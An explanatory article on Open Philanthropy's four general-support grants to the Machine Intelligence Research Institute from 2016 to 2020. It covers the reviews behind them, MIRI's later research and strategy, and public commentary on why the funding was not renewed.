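# Why Open Philanthropy's general support for MIRI ended after the 2020 grant

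## The grants from 2016 to 2020 and the reasons Open Philanthropy gave

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, concerned with the danger that advanced artificial intelligence could pose to humanity. It began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and spent its early years mostly writing and speaking about that danger. In 2013 it took its current name and turned to technical research, above all to "agent foundations", the mathematics of how an ideal reasoning agent should form beliefs and make decisions. Since about 2022 it has worked mainly on public communication and policy.

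Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is a grantmaking organisation. When it first funded MIRI, it was a joint initiative of staff from GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna (MIRI, 2016). Open Philanthropy's staff investigate and recommend grants, and Good Ventures pays for most of them. Good Ventures therefore keeps its own records, and its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* dates the first MIRI award to August 2016.

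That award was for general support, so MIRI could spend it on any of its work rather than on one named activity, as a project grant would require. A funder giving general support has to assess the whole organisation, including its research, people and plans.

Between 2016 and 2020, Open Philanthropy recommended four general-support grants to MIRI, totalling $14,606,250. The last and largest ran for two years. No further general-support grant followed, and neither organisation appears to have published a reason. Open Philanthropy did publish its reasons for making the grants, along with many doubts.

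| Awarded | Amount | Term | Average per year | How Open Philanthropy set the size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $500,000 | One year | $500,000 | Staff judgment after a technical review |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | $1,250,000 | Half of a conservative budget estimate |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | Two years | $1,326,250 | Averaged committee votes |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years | $3,851,875 | Averaged committee votes |

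The argument between the two sides began before the grants. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell who later ran Open Philanthropy, published a critique of MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, and argued against donating to it. MIRI's staff replied, and MIRI lists further public exchanges in 2013 and 2014.

### 2016: a review, and a grant in spite of it

Open Philanthropy's staff found MIRI's mathematics hard to judge, so they organised an unusually intensive review of it. According to Open Philanthropy's page for the 2016 grant, MIRI submitted five papers or results from the previous 18 months, favouring work by newer staff at Open Philanthropy's request. Four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) reviewed the four written papers, two advisers to a paper. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student supplied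 outside reviews. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, reviewed the fifth item, an unpublished result called logical induction, which they heard presented in person. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the whole research agenda. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

Four of the five items dealt with logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove or refute. For example, if nobody has computed some distant digit of π, a good reasoner should think it as likely to be a 5 as a 3, even though the answer is already fixed. The remaining paper dealt with reflection, the problem of how a program can reason reliably about programs like itself. Gödel's incompleteness theorems complicate this kind of reasoning.

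Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on agent foundations, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks from AI compared with other research it might fund. The staff held the second conclusion tentatively, and some advisers thought versions of the approach could be valuable. The reviewers found most of the work nontrivial but unimpressive. The staff judged that the work as a whole was about what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor.

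The paper on reflection got better reviews. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the paper's outside reviewer guessed that only about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately, and called the results an important milestone. One of the internal reviewers thought it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but still rated it less promising than usual as safety research, because they expected real AI systems to rely on heuristics rather than reason by proving theorems. This reviewer doubted the work's relevance, so better mathematics would not have been enough to win them over.

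Open Philanthropy's advisers shared that doubt, with a "strong consensus" that agent foundations was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the method of training large neural networks used to build today's leading systems. The staff also had reservations about MIRI's lack of hands-on experience with machine learning. And Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made some mainstream researchers more dismissive of the problem it wanted them to work on.

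Open Philanthropy still made a grant, partly because the staff did not fully trust their own assessment. Few people were qualified to judge MIRI's work, and Christiano, who had thought about these questions longer than the other advisers, was the most optimistic about MIRI. The grant was also partly recognition for past work. MIRI had been writing in depth about the problem of giving AI systems the right values since at least 2001, when hardly anyone else was, and the advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that this deserved some support. The staff hoped that MIRI would bring more researchers and more varied ideas into a small field, and that a newer research agenda closer to machine learning might turn out better. They counted the many hours that MIRI's senior staff had put into the review as grounds for part of the grant.

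Open Philanthropy wrote that it could have made a case for anything between nothing and $1.5 million a year. The top figure, which it would probably have committed for two years, would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. It chose $500,000, about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget at the time, because that amount best signalled its attitude.

MIRI told its supporters that the criticisms were in general reasonable, and its executive director, Nate Soares, accepted many of the reviewers' points. Soares (2016) responded more fully in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*. He wrote that two of the reviewed papers on logical uncertainty were not very interesting separately. One gave a way to assign probabilities consistent with the logical relations between claims, and the other gave a way to assign probabilities that reflect observed patterns. Surprisingly,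 the simple methods for doing each got in the way of doing both. Working on that conflict had led MIRI to logical induction, which the outside reviewers never saw.

Before the reviews came in, Soares had also recorded his predictions. He gave a 60% chance that an outside reviewer would call the first of the two papers "meh", and 20% each for good and bad. For the second, he gave good only an 8% chance. MIRI had warned that reviewers with so little time would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. If so, the lukewarm reviews were weak evidence about that progress, but a funder would also have almost no independent way to check it. Open Philanthropy reported the warning fairly and wrote that it saw no compelling alternative.

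An internal reviewer cited double Q-learning, which corrects a popular learning algorithm's known tendency to overestimate how good its situation is, as an example of good research in the area. Soares agreed that such work was worthwhile, but thought the machine learning community was well placed to do it without MIRI. Reviewing individual theorems could not settle what he suspected was the real disagreement, which was over how hard it would be to make smarter-than-human AI safe without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and whether basic research could change what kind of AI was developed first.

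Open Philanthropy came closest to publishing a reason to stop in advance when it discussed renewal on the 2016 grant page. It saw a strong chance of renewing the grant after one year. After two years, it expected to reassess MIRI in more depth, and to continue its support it would probably need a stronger and more easily evaluated case for the research, impressive results from the machine learning agenda, or some new kind of positive impact. It also wrote that without a stronger case for the research, it was unlikely to keep renewing support two to three years on.

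### 2017: one very good review

Instead, Open Philanthropy increased the funding earlier than planned, with a $3.75 million grant in October 2017. It attributed the grant mostly to a single new review of logical induction. The unnamed reviewer was a machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety and an outstanding reputation in the field. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of that standing who was comparably excited about MIRI's technical work.

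The review gave Open Philanthropy what it considered a much more robust case that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". That claim is about a small probability of a large payoff, so it is compatible with a low opinion of the research's likely value. Open Philanthropy added that the balance of its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical, and that it would not normally make a comparable grant on the strength of such a review alone. The review bore most directly on the earlier concern about technical quality, and Open Philanthropy did not claim that it answered the objection about deep learning.

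The second reason was that Open Philanthropy had by then made several more grants in AI safety, so a large one to MIRI no longer risked looking like an outsized endorsement.

One critic, who read the 2016 review as damning, had bet Carl Shulman, a researcher in the same circles, $1,000 at even odds that the next evaluation would not be more favourable. The critic conceded because it was more favourable, though Open Philanthropy was still sceptical. Shulman chose to have the money go to MIRI.

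MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) explains that the $1.25 million a year was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend from 2018 to 2020, and that it depended on MIRI's ability to raise the other half elsewhere. Open Philanthropy usually avoided supplying more than 50% of an organisation's money, so that the organisation would not become fragile by depending on one funder.

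### 2019 and 2020: larger sums, shorter explanations

From 2019, a small group of Open Philanthropy staff and trusted outside advisers decided how much MIRI should get, rather than a single programme officer. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes the process. Members read material from the organisations under consideration and met to discuss them, including how much more money each could use. Each member then voted on how to divide a fixed budget among the grantees, with the option of saving part of it for later. The average of the votes determined the size of each grant.

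An average like this is hard to explain afterwards. Two members could vote for the same amount for different reasons, and a member who thought MIRI should get very little would lower the figure without this showing in the published reasoning. MIRI was also competing for a share of a set budget, so its grant depended in part on what the members thought of the other organisations. Open Philanthropy said openly that it was trying this because it had struggled to decide how much to give these organisations, was not overseeing them as closely as it ideally would, and believed other donors sometimes thought its investigations were deeper than they were.

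The first grant the committee set for MIRI was $2,112,500 over two years, in addition to what remained of the 2017 money. MIRI (2019) said this raised Open Philanthropy's support from $1.4 million in 2018 to about $2.31 million in 2019, and told its supporters that the committee would also determine any future grants. In November 2019 Open Philanthropy added $540,000, bringing the total to $2,652,500. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* gives the reasons in one sentence, which says that Open Philanthropy saw the basic pros and cons much as it had in its earlier write-ups and that the committee's aggregated judgments had set the amount.

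The 2020 grant was nearly three times as large as the previous one, but Open Philanthropy explained it with the same sentence. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General support (2020)* (2020), dated 10 April, adds nothing of substance to that sentence. Its short paragraph on the $7.7 million grant refers back to the thousands of words Open Philanthropy wrote about the $500,000 grant in 2016. Open Philanthropy may have made the in-depth reassessment it had expected to make after two years in private, but neither this page nor the previous grant's page contains one.

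Taken literally, "similarly" means that in 2020 Open Philanthropy still held both its reasons for funding MIRI and its doubts about the research, even though that year's grant was its largest to MIRI. Nothing on the page suggests that the doubts had grown.

When it announced the 2020 grant, MIRI estimated that Open Philanthropy's money would cover roughly 60% of its predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021. It counted the new $7,703,750 and roughly $1.06 million still due from the 2019 grant (half of the original $2,112,500, or $1,056,250). The total was $8,760,000, or $4.38 million a year, which at 60% of the budget implies average spending of about $7.3 million a year. That is reasonably consistent with MIRI's 2019 fundraiser, which projected $6.8 million for 2020 and further growth after that (MIRI 2019). On these numbers, Open Philanthropy had exceeded the 50% it usually treated as a ceiling,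 and a decision not to renew would leave MIRI without a large part of its planned funding.

In November 2019, Karnofsky (2019) announced in *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo* that Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, would at first provide around $5 million a year for Open Philanthropy to allocate to work on the long-term future. Delo was to cover $1.46 million of the MIRI grant. Open Philanthropy abandoned the partnership after he faced legal charges, and a later note on the announcement said that it had never received any money from him and that Moskovitz and Tuna had paid in his place. MIRI received the same amount. The planned split explains why Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* gives the grant as $6,243,750, exactly $1.46 million below Open Philanthropy's figure.

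### Other payments, and the absence of a fifth grant

A few smaller sums under MIRI's name do not belong in the total. In 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended a $150,000 project grant for MIRI to pay stipends to programmers who wanted to retrain for AI safety. This grant accounts for the difference between the $1.25 million of general support that MIRI received in 2018 and the $1.4 million it reported for that year.

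Other money passed through MIRI to AI Impacts, a project that studies strategic questions about advanced AI. In 2018, Open Philanthropy recommended $100,000 over two years for AI Impacts, renewing support it had first given in December 2016. Good Ventures' *AI Impacts — General Support (2020)* records another $50,000 in November 2020. That payment came after MIRI's final general-support grant, so a search for grants involving MIRI could make it seem that MIRI's own funding lasted longer than it did.

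No later general-support grant to MIRI has turned up. A 2025 copy of Open Philanthropy's page for the 2019 grant links to three other MIRI grants, the most recent from 2020. This is only modest evidence, because the list omits the 2016 grant and so is incomplete.

The committee that set MIRI's 2020 grant was still setting grants in February 2021, halfway through that grant's two years. They included $7.5 million that Open Philanthropy recommended for the Centre for Effective Altruism. So MIRI's funding didn't lapse because the committee stopped work soon after the 2020 award. MIRI's grant would have come up for renewal around the beginning of 2022. According to a note that Open Philanthropy later put on the committee's page, the committee closed in February 2022 and two new teams replaced it. The people who had voted on MIRI's grants therefore stopped doing so at about the time a new vote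 was due. That could be a coincidence, but whoever considered MIRI next, if anyone did, may have worked by different rules.

Open Philanthropy's grant pages cover only the grants it made, so they don't show why its support for MIRI ended. The amounts they list are reliable, but the reasons are only those Open Philanthropy chose to publish. There would be no page whether MIRI applied again and was rejected or never applied. The 2016 renewal test is the only published standard Open Philanthropy might have used to end its support, and nothing it wrote about the later grants shows whether anyone applied that test.

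## What MIRI said about its research and plans after 2020

From 2017 to 2020, while Open Philanthropy's general support helped pay for all of MIRI's work, MIRI concentrated on new research directions, which it mostly kept private.

### Research that donors could not inspect

In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) outlined MIRI's new research directions but withheld the technical details. The ideas came from Soares, his colleague Benya Fallenstein and MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. Their most ambitious aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the procedure developers use to train neural networks. Gradient descent adjusts a network's internal numbers in small steps that reduce its errors, and it works even when nobody understands how the finished network reaches its answers. MIRI wanted a method that would apply just as widely but produce systems people could understand and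 direct. It did not expect to match gradient descent on speed or cost.

MIRI was also looking for parts of cognition that could be made transparent without going back to the hand-written rules of early AI, and it was running software experiments on particular alignment problems. All this work needed programmers, and Soares wrote that good engineers from many backgrounds could now speed up the research. Previously, MIRI had only known how to use a rare kind of mathematician. This change probably helps explain why MIRI could use so much more money in 2020 than in 2016.

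The purpose was still what Soares called "deconfusion", which means being able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example was infinity. At ten he was puzzled that adding 8 to infinity still gave infinity, and in his view the best mathematicians of 1700 were too. By 20 he was no longer puzzled, because he could learn the concepts that later mathematicians had worked out. He likewise valued logical induction, the result that had impressed Open Philanthropy's reviewer in 2017, because it provided a theory of probability for mathematical statements when a few years earlier nobody could write one down.

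Progress of this kind is hard to show to a funder. Soares conceded that, for the time being, people would have to judge it mostly by abstract argument, with few working demonstrations to support it. He also wrote that anyone who wasn't excited by logical induction probably wouldn't be excited by the new work, and most of Open Philanthropy's advisers in 2016 hadn't been excited by logical induction. The new programme also did little to meet their objection about deep learning, since MIRI was now betting on finding an alternative to it. Soares thought that even big improvements in the robustness of existing systems would leave an advanced AI built on similar principles too opaque to align.

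MIRI then made its work even harder to judge by adopting a policy it called "nondisclosed-by-default". It kept results internal unless someone specifically decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular safety benefit.

One reason was MIRI's fear of helping others build dangerous AI sooner. Soares compared two kinds of discovery, using interval arithmetic and probability theory as examples. Interval arithmetic calculates a lower and an upper bound for each answer. It is safe to publish because it makes results more trustworthy without speeding anything up. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to discovering the machine learning methods that can. MIRI couldn't tell in advance which kind of discovery it would make.

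MIRI also meant the policy to help its researchers think. Several of them, including Soares, had noticed themselves shying away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't yet checked, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to share nothing. Soares also doubted that outsiders would get much from half-finished ideas, which took a long time to explain.

Soares acknowledged that the policy had drawbacks, including that it would be "harder for prospective donors to know whether our work is worth supporting", and he expected MIRI to feel the full effect of this one. He thought the policy was workable partly because money had become less of a constraint, presumably thanks in part to Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant.

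In 2016 Open Philanthropy had wanted a case for MIRI's research that was easier to evaluate, and MIRI's 2018 secrecy policy made the research harder to evaluate. But Open Philanthropy awarded the 2019 and 2020 grants after MIRI had announced that policy, so secrecy alone can't explain why the grants stopped. The committee members who set those grants may have seen more than the public did, and may also have been willing to wait for results.

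### The 2020 update

In December 2019 MIRI reported "steady progress" on the new research directions, but also disappointment at the concrete results so far. Open Philanthropy awarded its largest grant to MIRI two months later. In December 2020 MIRI told its supporters that its leaders had become more pessimistic (MIRI 2020). It quoted Soares, who wrote that the search for an alternative to gradient descent, the project he had been most excited about, had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there.

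Soares did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the problem or the underlying theory. Part of the trouble was that the work was slow. He believed alignment researchers faced a deadline, and that a project this slow was worth abandoning for one with a real chance of shaping the first very advanced systems. Many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory, and a few staff stayed on to try to rescue the work. Others moved to different experiments, and some left.

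MIRI had no replacement ready, and Soares described it as "regrouping". It might become a home for several unrelated approaches, commit to one new approach after a period of exploration, or continue parts of the old programme in another form. It was also considering leaving Berkeley. Its leaders were no keener on other people's alignment research than before the setback, and they warned that MIRI's next work was unlikely to resemble what was popular elsewhere.

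The money had also paid for some public research. MIRI highlighted Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a way of describing agents without taking the boundary between an agent and its surroundings as given. It also highlighted Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses considered. Evan Hubinger, another MIRI researcher, had published a comparison of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI, which was much closer to the questions machine learning researchers were asking. A funder could assess all of this work, but MIRI cautioned that it was not representative of its research as a whole.

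In the same update, MIRI announced that it would not hold a fundraiser that winter because its research programme was in transition and because supporters had already given generously that year. The largest contribution by far was $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy. MIRI said it would make its case to donors once its plans were firmer. In a shorter notice on LessWrong, a forum that many of its supporters read, MIRI wrote, "Our funding situation is good".

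All this happened ten months after Open Philanthropy awarded the grant, and the grant still had more than a year left. MIRI therefore had time to find a new plan before the question of renewal came up, but it did not settle on one.

### From alignment research to an international halt

In December 2024, MIRI wrote that it had scaled back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021 and re-evaluated its strategy in 2021 and 2022 (MIRI 2024). During that time it gave smaller-scale support to agent foundations and to what remained of the 2017 programme, while its senior people looked for better plans and argued with other researchers about how bad the situation was. The last Open Philanthropy grant ran out in the middle of this period. If MIRI had asked for another two years of general support at the beginning of 2022, it would still have been deciding what to do.

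MIRI changed direction in 2023. It had lost most of its remaining hope that anyone would solve the technical problem in time. The release of ChatGPT had also set off a wide public discussion of AI, and policymakers and ordinary people took the danger of extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. Malo Bourgon, who had run MIRI's daily operations for years, became chief executive that October and set out the new strategy in January 2024. Its main aim was an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better and could keep reckless actors from controlling them. MIRI would support that aim by communicating with a broad audience. Technical research continued, but probably with a lower priority.

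MIRI took up its campaign to halt AI development more than a year after the last grant expired, so an objection to the campaign can't be the reason there was no new grant in early 2022. It could be a reason there was none in 2024 or 2025, since a funder might well decline to pay for such a campaign.

In the December 2024 statement, MIRI wrote that it did not know how many of the funders who had supported its alignment research in 2019 would want to support communication and policy work. It thought raising money might be easier, since the argument for the new strategy was simpler and less technical, or harder, in which case it would have to cut back its plans drastically. A year later, MIRI (2025) repeated the doubt about its past funders when it launched its first fundraiser in six years. Open Philanthropy had been one of its largest funders in 2019, but MIRI did not name any funders in either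 passage.

### Remarks about Open Philanthropy

We found no post, newsletter or staff comment in which MIRI explains why Open Philanthropy's grants ended or says whether it applied for another. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) thanks Dustin Moskovitz for a $10 million gift but does not mention the earlier grants.

The closest thing to an explanation is in Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025). He recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that two reports represented the organisation's outlook, and that this "would be the sort of worldview that controlled MIRI's chances of getting funding". Ajeya Cotra had put the median date for transformative AI at about 2050 in one report, from 2020, and Joe Carlsmith had estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI at around 5% in the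 other. Yudkowsky thought both were badly wrong. He understood the staff to mean that MIRI should address its case to those premises if it wanted money.

He gave no date and no names. Carlsmith's report came out in 2021, so if Yudkowsky remembers the details correctly, the conversation probably took place after the last grant, perhaps while a further one was still possible. He also wrote that he had not engaged much with what he then considered a "lost cause", and added in a reply that he had stopped spending effort on an organisation he saw as "irredeemably broken". Both remarks were about trying to change Open Philanthropy's mind. He may have felt the same about asking it for money, but he did not say so, and Soares, not Yudkowsky, was the executive director at the time.

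Several people who knew Open Philanthropy disputed Yudkowsky's description of it. He had said in advance that he would not be impressed that staff were free to hold other opinions, and had asked for evidence that people with shorter timelines or higher risk estimates had controlled substantial funding. One commenter replied that many of the staff had put the risk above 10% and had median timelines under 30 years, and that most of the AI safety money had probably gone to work aimed at such scenarios. Another thought that most of the people making AI grants had found Carlsmith's estimate too low.

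The part about timelines also doesn't fit well with what Open Philanthropy had published about MIRI. In 2016, its advisers' worry about deep learning concerned transformative AI arriving *within* 20 years, and someone who expected it in 2050 should have worried less. If the commenter is right, and the money mostly went to work aimed at shorter timelines, MIRI's slow, foundational research would have looked worse. The disagreement over the size of the risk is easier to connect with funding, since MIRI's whole case depended on the danger being very great, but Open Philanthropy had known about that disagreement through four grants.

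### A weaker case, or less need to ask

MIRI's statements give considerable support to the idea that its case for renewal was weaker by 2022. By its own account, its largest programme had failed, and it had published little that a funder could use to judge the programme's value. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, answered questions under *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*. He thought a research push that he dated to 2020 and 2021 had been "absolutely the right bet" but had produced "(essentially) nothing". His dates are later than those of the 2017 programme, so he may have meant its last phase or a later effort. He thought much better of the agent foundations work, which he called a "slam dunk at the time".

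Sabien also wrote that MIRI was looking for donors willing to fund a range of unusual projects, each with a small chance of success, without a full justification of every one. He said donors who wanted something more definite should give MIRI less. He was speaking for himself about a public appeal in 2025, but his description fairly captures what general-support grants to MIRI had always involved. None of this shows that Open Philanthropy decided against another grant because of the failed programme. It had funded MIRI's research before despite strong doubts, and a funder making long-shot bets expects most of them to fail.

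In 2024, MIRI wrote that it hadn't needed to raise additional funds in some time, thanks to the major support it received in 2020 and 2021 and to its reduced research ambitions. The 2020 support included Open Philanthropy's own grant. In May 2021, two cryptocurrency donors gave MIRI nearly $20 million in total, according to its *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021). MIRI was therefore not short of money when Open Philanthropy's grant ran out.

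The lack of a 2020 fundraiser doesn't show that MIRI never asked Open Philanthropy for more money, because an organisation can skip a public appeal and still apply to large funders. In the same update that called off the fundraiser, MIRI announced a new $563,000 award from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaking programme financed largely by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

The two explanations also overlap, because MIRI needed less money and had less research to offer funders once it cut back its work. In December 2020, MIRI had already given both its unsettled plans and its healthy finances as its reasons for not holding a fundraiser.

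## What the donor, grantmakers and observers said about funding MIRI

Neither Moskovitz nor anyone at Open Philanthropy seems to have said publicly why MIRI's general support ended. Holden Karnofsky, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, would probably know. Alexander Berger, who now leads the organisation, Ajeya Cotra, who worked on its AI grants, and Luke Muehlhauser, who runs its AI governance and policy team, might know too. Some of them have written at length about how Open Philanthropy chooses what to fund, but that is only indirect evidence about MIRI.

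Open Philanthropy's two-year 2020 grant to MIRI would have come up for renewal around the beginning of 2022. Much of the commentary also concerns later events, which can't explain why no new grant followed then but may explain why the funding never restarted.

### Early 2022

Karnofsky's closest account of his thinking at the relevant time is his reply to Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He recalled that in November 2021 he had put the chance of transformative AI at 50% by 2060 and at least 10% by 2036. He considered the latter "plenty to motivate urgent action", and he had spent significant time on what Open Philanthropy should do if only ten, five or three years remained. This is first-hand evidence against Yudkowsky's belief that a forecast of 2050 controlled the grants, although Karnofsky was defending his own record.

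He also wrote that many people with the shortest timelines had wanted more aggressive funding of alignment research and less effort on policy. He remembered a fairly common attitude that grantmakers should try to give out as much money as possible and generously fund anything that could plausibly absorb it. Looking back, he did not wish Open Philanthropy had adopted more of that attitude.

Karnofsky did not mention MIRI. But if he felt the same way in early 2022, he would have had little reason to give another large grant to an organisation that was well funded and still looking for a research plan. This is a guess about his reasoning, but it fits the dates.

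If anyone turned MIRI down at that point, it was more likely Open Philanthropy's staff than Moskovitz. Oliver Habryka, a longtime Open Philanthropy grantee who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the LessWrong forum, has written that Good Ventures used to approve practically every grant Open Philanthropy recommended. Moskovitz similarly wrote in 2024 that he had "deferred for a really long time, until it became too much". He also mentioned an earlier attempt to deal with the problem grant by grant, but gave no date, so he could have quietly objected in 2022.

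### The pause of November 2022

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had briefly been a second very large donor in the fields Open Philanthropy supported. That month Open Philanthropy paused most new "longtermist" commitments, its term for work on AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of effective altruism, the movement of people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. It kept making some grants, mainly urgent or small ones that seemed very likely to meet its future standard. It hoped to decide on that standard within a month or so, and later announced that it had ended the pause and worked out guidance for a new, higher standard.

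MIRI's last grant had ended most of a year before the pause, so the pause cannot explain the original non-renewal. It was also too short to explain the years without a grant that followed. The higher bar could have mattered for longer. If MIRI had applied in 2023, it would have faced a stricter standard than in 2020 while it had barely begun to carry out its new strategy.

### Good Ventures' exits in June 2024

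In June 2024 Berger wrote on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, that Good Ventures was leaving a handful of "sub-causes" that made up less than 5% of its annual giving. By default, it would also not enter new areas in the near term. Berger apologised to the affected grantees, who already knew about the decision. He added that Open Philanthropy would now set a higher bar for any grant that might use up Good Ventures' limited "bandwidth", so Open Philanthropy's staff would be less free to fund what they liked.

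Neither organisation published a list of what Good Ventures was leaving. Readers asked why, and Moskovitz answered many of them himself, objecting when they reduced his reasons to public relations. He wrote that other resources were scarcer for him than money, naming "energy, attention, stress, political influence". Every additional area used up some of these, which was harder for him to accept where he lacked conviction. He gave insect welfare as an example. After thinking about it for a long time, he was still not convinced that it was a better use of money than helping chickens, cows or pigs, and he preferred that someone who felt strongly about it take over.

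He also felt responsible for what grantees did with his money. When a commenter suggested giving an endowment to an independent grantmaker, so that Good Ventures could disclaim the grantmaker's choices, Moskovitz replied that he had once proposed this himself and that the team had talked him out of it. Critics would still hold him responsible. He wrote that people in San Francisco resented him for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney, though he hadn't voted for Boudin. Good Ventures had funded a group for unrelated work in 2019, and the group later supported Boudin.

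Moskovitz directed some of his sharpest criticism at the rationalist community, the circle around LessWrong that tries to improve human reasoning and took up AI risk early. Rationalists often practise what they call decoupling, judging an idea separately from its associations and from the other opinions of the person who holds it. Moskovitz thought this had in practice become a purity test that brought in people with fringe views. He told Habryka that if rationalists wanted "carte blanche in how they spend money", they should find funders who believed in their approach. "I don't want to be responsible for that community anymore," he wrote, "even if it seems to have positive EV" (expected value). He added that he did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough either.

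None of these comments mentions MIRI. Habryka listed it among the organisations and people whose earlier funding he thought had helped attract other large donors, such as Jaan Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin. Moskovitz doubted the claim about the donors and did not mention MIRI in his answer. He did, however, write that AI safety, MIRI's field, deserved more of Good Ventures' resources.

The exits can't explain why MIRI's grant ran out, because they came more than two years later. They are a much more plausible reason that nothing replaced it in 2024 or 2025. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, and few organisations have closer ties to the rationalist community than MIRI. A programme officer who had read Moskovitz's comments would have expected a MIRI grant to be hard to recommend. But Moskovitz's distance from the community did not permanently stop him from funding MIRI, which received $10 million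 from him in early 2026.

### "MIRI could not get OP funding"

Habryka made the most direct claim about MIRI shortly before the 2024 US presidential election. In a comment about Open Philanthropy ("OP"), he wrote that "MIRI could not get OP funding" and said the same of Lightcone and several other organisations. He thought a grantee now had to be someone who wouldn't say controversial things, annoy potential allies or strain Moskovitz's relationships.

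He opened by warning that he was speculating about deliberate and somewhat deceptive image management, which is hard to observe from outside. He was quite confident of the broad trends but thought he was more likely to be wrong here than on other subjects. Readers also had reason to allow for possible bias, because Open Philanthropy had stopped funding his own organisation and he had said in June that he considered its overall portfolio quite bad for the world.

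Habryka knew of several areas that Good Ventures had ruled out funding, including anything to do with building the rationality community. He said several Open Philanthropy staff had confirmed to him that an organisation working in one of these areas could lose support for everything else it did, with occasional exceptions where the area was a small part of its work. He also guessed that most broad public communication about AI, which was MIRI's main work by then, could not get funding unless it aligned very closely with Open Philanthropy's goals.

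Some replies disagreed. One commenter thought the absence of many familiar names was not evidence of a blacklist, because Open Philanthropy had only two grantmakers for technical AI safety and didn't fund much of it. Habryka answered that Open Philanthropy was still by far the largest funder in the field, with about $50 million a year for technical work. Another commenter called it "obviously false" that the people who had shaped the field could no longer get money, because many of them worked at AI companies or in government and didn't need any.

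A third objected that the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group also on Habryka's list, had received two large grants from Open Philanthropy, including £13.3 million in 2018. Habryka said he had meant present-day Open Philanthropy, which had drastically changed its process and priorities in 2023 and 2024. He thought it had funded almost everyone on his list, directly or indirectly, as late as 2022. By his dating, the exclusions he described began after the time for renewing MIRI's grant had passed.

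Karnofsky was in charge of Open Philanthropy's AI work when MIRI's support lapsed, so his departure can't have caused that. One reader suspected that the change followed from his stepping back, and Habryka has likewise said that an Open Philanthropy still under Karnofsky would probably be good for the world.

Habryka's comment also includes the Alignment Research Center and METR, which both study dangerous behaviour in AI systems. They had gone without Open Philanthropy's money for a different reason, having mostly avoided it to limit conflicts of interest. To outsiders, this would have looked much like Open Philanthropy refusing to fund them, but nothing suggests that MIRI also avoided its money.

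Habryka continued to make the broader argument. In *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, Telleen-Lawton (2025) introduced a podcast interview with him by saying that Habryka believed Open Philanthropy had "become stifled by the PR interests of its primary funder".

### Muehlhauser's replies

Luke Muehlhauser was MIRI's executive director before he joined Open Philanthropy, so he has inside knowledge of both organisations and ties to both. Soon after the 2024 election, he published a list of corrections to what he saw as common misconceptions about Open Philanthropy's AI funding.

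Two of them apply to any attempt to explain MIRI's case. He wrote that a decision not to fund someone "says nothing about why", and that most of the guesses he had come across were wrong. Very often Open Philanthropy turned down work it considered good and important because another funder suited it better or because other things had priority that quarter. He was defending his employer and gave no examples that outsiders could check, but he had seen the decisions, which hardly any of the people guessing had.

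Muehlhauser also said that disagreeing with Open Philanthropy did not disqualify anyone from funding. It had funded hundreds of people who rejected basic premises of its work on catastrophic risks, and its grantees sometimes campaigned for opposite policies. But most of its AI money went to basic research and training people rather than advocacy for specific measures, because its staff were very unsure how large the risks were and what would reduce them. A funder with those priorities could decline to pay for MIRI's campaign for an international halt without thinking badly of MIRI.

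Muehlhauser's account provides one check on Habryka's reliability. Habryka had written that Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work even slightly right of centre. Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures had ruled itself out as a funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI advocacy, but said the real limits were fuzzy and far from what Habryka had described. Habryka may likewise have overstated a real restriction in his claim about MIRI, though Muehlhauser did not comment on that claim.

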